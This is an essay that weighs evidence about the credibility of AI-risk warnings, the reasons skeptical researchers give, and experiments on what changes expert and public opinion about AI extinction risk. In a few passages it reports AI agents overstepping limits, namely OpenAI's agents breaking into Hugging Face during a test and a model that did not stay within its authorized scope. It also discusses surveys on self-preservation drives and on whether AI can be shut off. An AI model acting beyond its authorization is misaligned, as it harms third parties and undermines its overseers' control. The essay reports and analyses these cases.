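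Now suppose an engineer has to give up a fortune in order to speak. Few people would do that, perhaps 30% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. In the same 1,000 cases, 60 engineers would speak and be right and 40 would speak and be wrong, so the chance that the danger is real rises to 60%.

| What listeners observe | How often if the danger is real | How often if it isn't | Chance of danger afterwards |
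|---|---|---|---|
| Executive warns | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Executive says nothing | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Engineer makes a costly protest | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Engineer makes no costly protest | 70% | 95% | 16% |

Silence is very reassuring in this example only because we assumed that executives rarely keep quiet about a real danger. Tobacco executives kept quiet about one for decades. If an executive would call the product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing it called safe lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 17%. Listeners should be about as skeptical of a company's denial as of its warning.

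The last row is relevant to the popular retort that people who really believed AI might kill everyone would stop building it. Some would, so their staying is slight evidence against the danger. But most people keep their jobs whether the danger is real or not, so the estimate falls by only about four percentage points.

A personal sacrifice is good evidence against the charge of hype, since few people give up a fortune to advertise something. It is weaker evidence against the charge that the movement is a religion, because cult members may give away their houses when they expect a UFO that never arrives. If an engineer belongs to a movement whose members would make the sacrifice 20% of the time even without any danger, the protest raises the estimate to 27%, the same as the warning from the executive, who gave up nothing. Ten protests from the same circle of friends also count for much less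 than ten from strangers. To tell whether the engineer knows of a danger or only believes in one, listeners have to ask what the engineer saw, and whether people outside the movement who saw the same thing were also alarmed.

### What the speakers gave up

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others. Signing committed them to nothing, and all three executives went on building AI. Their signatures are about as good evidence as the executive's warning in the example, though they do refute the claim that only outsiders worry. The signatures of professors with no AI company to promote are better evidence, because those professors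 had less to gain and some risked looking foolish to their colleagues.

Elon Musk's record shows that signing an open letter can require little sacrifice. In March 2023 he signed one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

People who resign give up more, but how much varies. Hinton was 75 and wealthy when he left Google, so he gave up little money, though he said that part of him regretted his life's work. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He said that this put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the equity, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, according to an NDTV report of September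 2026. These are the closest real cases to the engineer in the example. They are strong evidence of sincerity, and even Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, has come to think that people at the companies mean what they say.

Employees who speak out and stay take a smaller risk. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Some signed anonymously, which suggests they expected punishment. Anthropic's employees gave their warnings in September 2026 under their own names. That may show unusual courage or a tolerant employer, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

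After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It stopped more work in September and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI lost weeks in a race, so it gave up more by pausing than it would have by making a statement. But a company that had just attacked another company by accident had legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it thought superhuman AI was centuries away. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next flagship by weeks. The day after the news about GPT-6.1,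 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Calling for the other two required very little sacrifice, because they depend on agreement from its rivals and several governments.

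Someone who thinks Amodei is a hypocrite would predict the dropped pledge, and so would someone who thinks he is afraid but believes a company that stops alone will be overtaken. The dropped pledge is therefore little evidence for either view over the other, though it shows that a company can abandon a promise to pause when keeping it becomes expensive. A binding agreement that slowed every leading company equally would be a better test, because Anthropic could not use fear of being overtaken as an excuse for turning it down.

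Newport thinks the companies' commitment to superintelligence is sincere and explains much of their recklessness, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on their winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, proving that employees believe their own warnings would clear them of selling hype, but it would also give regulators another reason to watch their employers.

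## What skeptical AI researchers say when asked

Many people who build AI are not worried about it, and neither their funding nor survey percentages explain why. Researchers have given their reasons in several studies. Their answers also help us check whether skeptical researchers just haven't come across the arguments, as some advocates assume.

### Ninety-seven interviews before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group. For the first 11 interviews to be published, Gates emailed strangers, paid them to take part, and spent 40 to 60 minutes giving reasons for concern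 and asking what they thought (Gates 2022, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*).

The interviews centered on three claims:

1. People will eventually build AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives.
2. Highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous.
3. Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and this is dangerous.

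At some point in the conversation, 73 people accepted the first claim, 55 the second and 55 the third. Many of them wavered. At some point 58 people rejected the second claim, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. Of the academics who answered both questions about danger, 44% accepted both claims.

About 22% of the researchers thought that AI of this kind would never exist. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it, which is a doubt about present methods, not an argument that no machine could do it. Some were also less sure than they first sounded, since nine of the 30 people who said "never" at some point also gave a date, and two of those dates were within 50 years. Of the 73 who expected such AI, 32% thought it would arrive within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, though some gave more than one answer.

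The researchers who rejected the second claim often said that the field would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, or that developers would test their systems before releasing them. Others thought that designers would choose a system's goals well enough, that alignment didn't have to be perfect, or that people have badly aligned goals too and the world copes. Researchers usually replied to the third claim that nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that people or other AIs would supervise it. Seventeen researchers volunteered that they worried more about people misusing AI.

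Most of these replies concern what would happen once a powerful system existed, rather than the implausibility, credibility or timing objection. An advocate could therefore prove that superhuman AI was possible and close without answering any of them. Several are predictions about how developers will behave, and there is now some evidence on those. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which counts against relying on tests to contain a dangerous system. But internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

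Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. A lasting effect on beliefs was reported more often by people who had not accepted the second claim (21 of 35) than by those who had (21 of 47).

That is a high rate for a single conversation, but the researchers weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, so someone who had become more confident that the argument was weak could also have answered yes. They were also reporting on their own beliefs to the person who had interviewed and paid them, and there was no comparison group. None of the 13 who had shown some interest in working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, reported doing anything new. The figure is better evidence that researchers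 will think about the subject if someone raises it politely than that the interviews persuaded them.

The counts in the interviews are also rough, because Gates skipped some questions when a researcher seemed frustrated, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release, so the dates people gave are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. The replies about testing and supervision are less dated because they don't depend on when the technology arrives.

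### What researchers thought the public got wrong

Researchers had described a different disagreement in 2016, when AI Impacts asked them in a survey how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Most of the 118 who answered attributed the concerns largely to misunderstanding, and 74 said what the misunderstandings were. Grace (2017) sorted and paraphrased their answers.

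She thought the three leading categories came down to one view. The public sees a few impressive examples and assumes AI can do much more, when those examples are a large share of everything it can do. Systems often fail when a problem changes slightly, and every problem has to be specified very precisely. Nobody knows how to make general AI, and even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat would be wildly ambitious.

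Grace is an advocate, but she conceded the point. She wrote that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right about the state of the art and machine learning researchers were wrong, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought. She also suspected that some respondents had misjudged the people they were criticizing. Many researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon.

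The researchers' description was fair in 2016, but part of it is now out of date, since a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. The complaint about precisely specified problems holds up better, because AI still does best on tasks with clear criteria for success. Knowing what their systems could do at the time didn't make the respondents good at predicting what later systems would do. By the latest survey in the series, researchers expected machines that can do every task about two decades sooner.

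### A survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into statements and asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with them. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superhuman AI. The group columns in the table give average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

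| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
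| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

If the same people answered each question, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These answers are compatible, because AI could contribute to a catastrophe long before AGI exists. One respondent thought the real danger was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow harms such as growing inequality. So the 77% agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks doesn't show that most experts fear superhuman AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam interprets a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers as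 suggesting that they are not concerned about an existential threat.

Field found that certain answers tended to go together. People with the "tool" view held that AI will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Field did not sort the respondents into two camps, so nobody knows how many hold either view in full. Still, these correlations help explain why arguments about dates often don't address the real disagreement, since someone who regards AI as a tool may accept that it will outperform every scientist by 2035 and still not fear it.

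The sample was small and partly hand-picked. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field carried out the study. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents who stated their occupation, and their average on every statement is a multiple of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people. Their answers differed greatly from everyone else's, but so few people, mostly from one program, can't represent the profession.

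### Four readings and little change

Field also tested whether reading an argument changed the experts' minds. The survey randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a dramatic account of the near future
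- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

Participants rated the statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field takes the small changes as evidence that experts have robust worldviews that resist argument. The experiment was too weak to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between texts. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of what a book or a long conversation can do.

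Some of those who objected to their text gave reasons. One wrote that "trends" can't predict the future and that anyone who extended Moore's law far enough would end up with transistors smaller than physics allows. Another complained of drama without evidence. The first objection goes too far, since some trends do continue for decades, but it is right to ask advocates who rely on a trend why it should continue.

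### Whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism

Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The most quotable evidence concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. In the survey, 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably considerably more, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's statement that only 21% had.

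People who knew AI safety concepts were less skeptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

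Even that weak link may not mean that knowledge reduces skepticism. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the belief may come before the reading. Safety researchers, whose job involves knowing these terms, account for only part of the link. Their average of 1.3 means that none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven were among those familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise that group's rate of agreement from 15% to a little over 20%, which is still about half the rate for the rest.

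The survey also tested whether experts knew the term "instrumental convergence," but people can have an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, yet about half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation.

The same reasoning could be turned against advocates, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains why skeptics are calm, a skeptic can explain advocates' alarm in the same way. Field accounts for the gap in machine learning knowledge by saying that the concerned think about future systems and not about the failures of present ones. That is reasonable, but skeptics can similarly say that they know less about safety research because they specialize in existing systems. Gates's interviews also give little support to the charge against advocates, since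 researchers who accepted both claims about danger tended to work at higher-ranked universities. However, the analysis tested many such correlations, and a few would appear by chance.

Those interviews test Field's suggestion better, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone before asking what they thought. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Of those who had, a little over 60% accepted the claim that AI will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, compared with a little over half of those who hadn't. So researchers who had just met the argument accepted it nearly as often as those who already knew of the subject.

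Researchers who know the subject well also disagree with one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group isn't representative of the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the invitations went largely to people who had written papers on self-improving AI, taken part in related workshops or already knew the interviewers. Even in this group, academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Some of the academics had written about AI that improves itself, so their doubts probably don't come from unfamiliarity with the subject. Company researchers may have seen evidence that academics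 haven't, though they also have more to gain if the growth is real.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics worked together to find the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

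At the start, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate may not have caused the concerned group's drop, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

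Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also expected very capable AI. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%.

Participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many ordinary capabilities mattered even less, although people argue about both constantly.

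The institute gives an example of a question that counted as fairly informative. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.41%. Even after a worrying answer, the skeptic's estimate would be far below the concerned group's 20%. The small effects are not surprising, since people who expected an upcoming result to bring their views closer would already disagree less.

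The groups differed much more about speed and about how the world usually works. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. But the skeptics still gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, compared with 40% in the concerned group. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Neither starting point is a mistake that more reading about AI would obviously correct.

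One reader objected that the question about displacement left unclear whether it covered a world where people willingly defer to AI advisers that serve them well, so the gap of 405 years may partly reflect different interpretations. The institute also picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and debate may shift undecided people's views more. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later reported the project in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

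Some skeptical researchers haven't met the arguments, as was true of most of the people Gates interviewed, and advocates can find out by asking. But explaining the arguments may not settle the matter. The skeptics in the institute's project, one of whom described even a 1% risk as high, could summarize the other side's arguments well, but eight weeks of debate hardly changed their median estimate. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them more than theory. The break-ins of July 2026 are closer to that kind of evidence than any argument is, although breaking into a company is not the same as escaping shutdown.

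## Experiments on what changes the public's mind

Eight weeks of debate hardly moved a group of committed skeptics, but most people have never spent an hour on the subject and might be easier to persuade. Many already partly agree, since 59% of the Americans Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2023 endorsed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting it. Some thought other problems were more urgent, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and some said AI might become a threat but wasn't one yet.

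Researchers and campaigners have tried many ways of answering people who raise these objections. Only some of them randomly assigned people to messages, and hardly any checked whether people ended up better informed.

### Arguments with and without counterarguments

In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds and published the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

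Some rounds listed counterarguments under the argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main round, 500 people saw no counterarguments. Of these, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

That is roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If the arguments did nothing and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would appear in about one in 15 polls. A result as large as the one with counterarguments would appear in only about one in 80. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so something else about those rounds could explain part of the difference.

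One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst at raising people's estimates but third best on the "compelling" scale. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people found it compelling because it's a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. People may have been rating whether the argument was sound, since nobody had told them to rate whether it was frightening. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

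The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although advocates use it constantly. Its wording in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* explains why. It said that the median members of several expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Participants' own estimates before reading anything had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% or less has a good reason to lower their estimate, so the argument may have informed people quite well even though it didn't alarm them. The poll also didn't test higher figures, such as the 10% median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, or the opinion of one well-known scientist like Geoffrey Hinton.

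The arguments that raised estimates most described humans with bad or unusual values gaining too much power, AI speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI agents with goals of their own raised them less. Only about 45 people read each argument, so another poll could easily produce a different order. AI Impacts called its work a "small and scrappy poll" and said it had done no careful analysis or error checking. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "<1%".

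More people appear persuaded when they are asked directly whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot that an advocate describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79% then said they were more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, only 20% gave a higher number the second time. The material was different, but people who have just read a warning may also say out of politeness that it worked.

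### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

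The 89 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
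| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because the regulars had already heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from two people's answers. The survey also asked only after the event how familiar people had been with the subject, so those Soares had just impressed may have been more willing to say they had known little.

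The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their mean estimate at the start was about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people or of answering the same question twice. The second survey came right after the event, too early to show whether the change lasted. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits, but the event is weak evidence about how a skeptical audience would react.

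The Harvard audience heard counterarguments, and its average estimate still rose. One difference from the AI Impacts polls is that Soares was there to answer the counterarguments. A commenter on those polls suggested printing a reply under each counterargument. A cheap experiment could randomly assign people to read counterarguments with or without replies, and advocates would learn more from it than from another before-and-after survey.

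### Humanlike words and a frightening packet

Critics often blame the public's fears on language that makes software sound like a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such language may make speculative machine minds seem vivid, but that nobody has established how much it contributes to fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording on 718 Americans. Each read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

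Humanlike wording made almost no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, the results favored no difference between the two versions, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. Years of humanlike headlines could still have an effect that a single reading doesn't. But an advocate who drops the word "thinks" to satisfy a critic probably loses nothing.

Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report that the data on social impact were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing about 37 times as probable. The result on loss of control, the subject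 closest to superhuman AI, was inconclusive.

Only the first of those results is firm. On safety testing and loss of control, participants answered one set of questions before reading and a different set after, always in the same order. If the second set was easier to agree with, people would seem to have changed their minds when they hadn't. The researchers also measured the packet's effect by comparing its readers' answers before and after, with no comparison group.

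Alarming text can evidently change the public's views a little, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also did. But Field's short readings did not clearly change experts' views.

### Making the danger feel close

Giving an early date may not help advocates answer the timing objection, though they are often tempted to give the earliest one they can defend. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to be told that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to be given no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

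The only date that caused a statistically significant rise in worry about job loss was 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that Menon and Zhang thought this date might have seemed more credible. The result doesn't show that 2060 is the best date to give people, because one group can narrowly pass a significance test while another narrowly fails it. The experiment was also limited to jobs, and people may find early dates easier to believe now than they did in 2024. Still, it doesn't support naming a near year to get attention.

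Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a more personal way to make a danger feel closer than giving a date. Participants described their lives to an AI system, then spent about six minutes writing a story with it in which a misfortune had already happened to them. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Writing the story made the problem feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments.

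The effect on support for policies was much less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but support for science funding rose by 0.16. Support for science funding was also not significantly higher than among people who had used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. As at Harvard, the people who knew least about the subject tended to change their views most. Neither experiment was about AI, but together with Menon and Zhang's they suggest that it is easier to make a danger feel close than to get people to support doing something about it.

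Convincing voters that AI is dangerous may do little to make it a political priority for them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority.

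### Messages and messengers

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that campaigners should talk about something other than existential risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

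This method forces people to rank messages, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them worked. It also measures which messages people find compelling, which can be badly misleading, as the music argument shows. The team comes from campaigning, communications and policy organizations and wants to mobilize people, and its advice may be sound for that purpose. But talking about jobs doesn't answer the objection that superhuman AI is impossible.

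*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the polling firm Engagious, came closer to testing an answer. It describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to react to scripts about AI as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

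But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI dehumanizes them. Participants weren't randomly assigned to scripts either, so any difference in results can't be attributed to the Hugging Face story alone.

The July groups also supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants AI companies to report serious incidents may therefore not have to convince people about superhuman AI first.

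People can discount a speaker for good or bad reasons. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some read a general warning first, and in one experiment a third group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. According to the title, the intervention helped people resist persuasion. Such warnings are useful against a dishonest persuader but could also make people resist an honest one. A critic who starts with a speaker's funding may win over an audience without addressing the speaker's argument.

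### Conversations, corrections and admitted uncertainty

A campaign volunteer reports in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that people who answer the door are now willing to discuss even extinction. That is encouraging, but people are often polite to volunteers, and nobody seems to have run a large randomized experiment on these conversations. The best evidence on whether conversations change minds comes from other topics.

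Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. In the first, which was about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments. Others gave the same arguments but also asked voters about their own experiences, listened without judging them and told stories in return. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but conversations that included exchanging stories reduced hostility to immigrants for at least four months.

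The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd. It may also depend on the subject, since most voters can remember being an outsider or needing help, but nobody has a memory that bears on whether language models will lead to superhuman AI. Listening without judgment is still worth trying because it takes little effort and might help. The experiments don't show that arguments are useless on a technical question, where the listener may simply lack a fact.

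Advocates can correct factual errors with less risk than many people think. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that after reading a correction, some conservatives believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. This became known as the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired.

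The four researchers later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs about the facts became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. Something similar probably happens with AI. A skeptic who says that no model can learn an unfamiliar game will probably accept the ARC-AGI-3 scores and still think that superhuman AI is a fantasy. Seth Baum used research on misinformation to propose ways to counter false claims about superintelligence, but his proposals still need testing on that subject.

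Advocates may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look weak. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. An advocate who says "between 5 and 20 percent" should therefore lose less trust than one who says "nobody really knows". But the experiments used narrow ranges around figures about the present. Forecasts of superhuman AI can span decades, and ranges that wide may reduce trust more.

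There is weak evidence that confident prose helps. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts about artificial sweeteners through a long chain of AI systems. A cautious text came out sounding more certain, and readers found it more credible than the original. They also preferred the rewritten version of a text that was already assertive, so general polish may explain the whole effect. The more authoritative tone didn't bring a matching change in what readers said they would do.

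### Persuasion and accuracy

Experience is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues asked 1,524 people who work in politics to predict which of 172 messages would persuade the public, and compared their answers with experiments on more than 67,000 people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), they report that the professionals did barely better than chance and no better than ordinary people. Engagious also failed to foresee that its script would need a real incident. An advocate who is sure that a phrase works should doubt it about as much as any other untested forecast.

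A persuasion test will favor a false message if it persuades people. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI in March 2026, and 57% said it was advancing too fast. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the firm of then measuring how well a false claim about AI and jobs moved voters toward Democratic candidates. ITIF is a think tank with donors in the technology industry, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check its main complaint by comparing the claim with research on employment. If the claim is false, a large effect on voters makes it more harmful.

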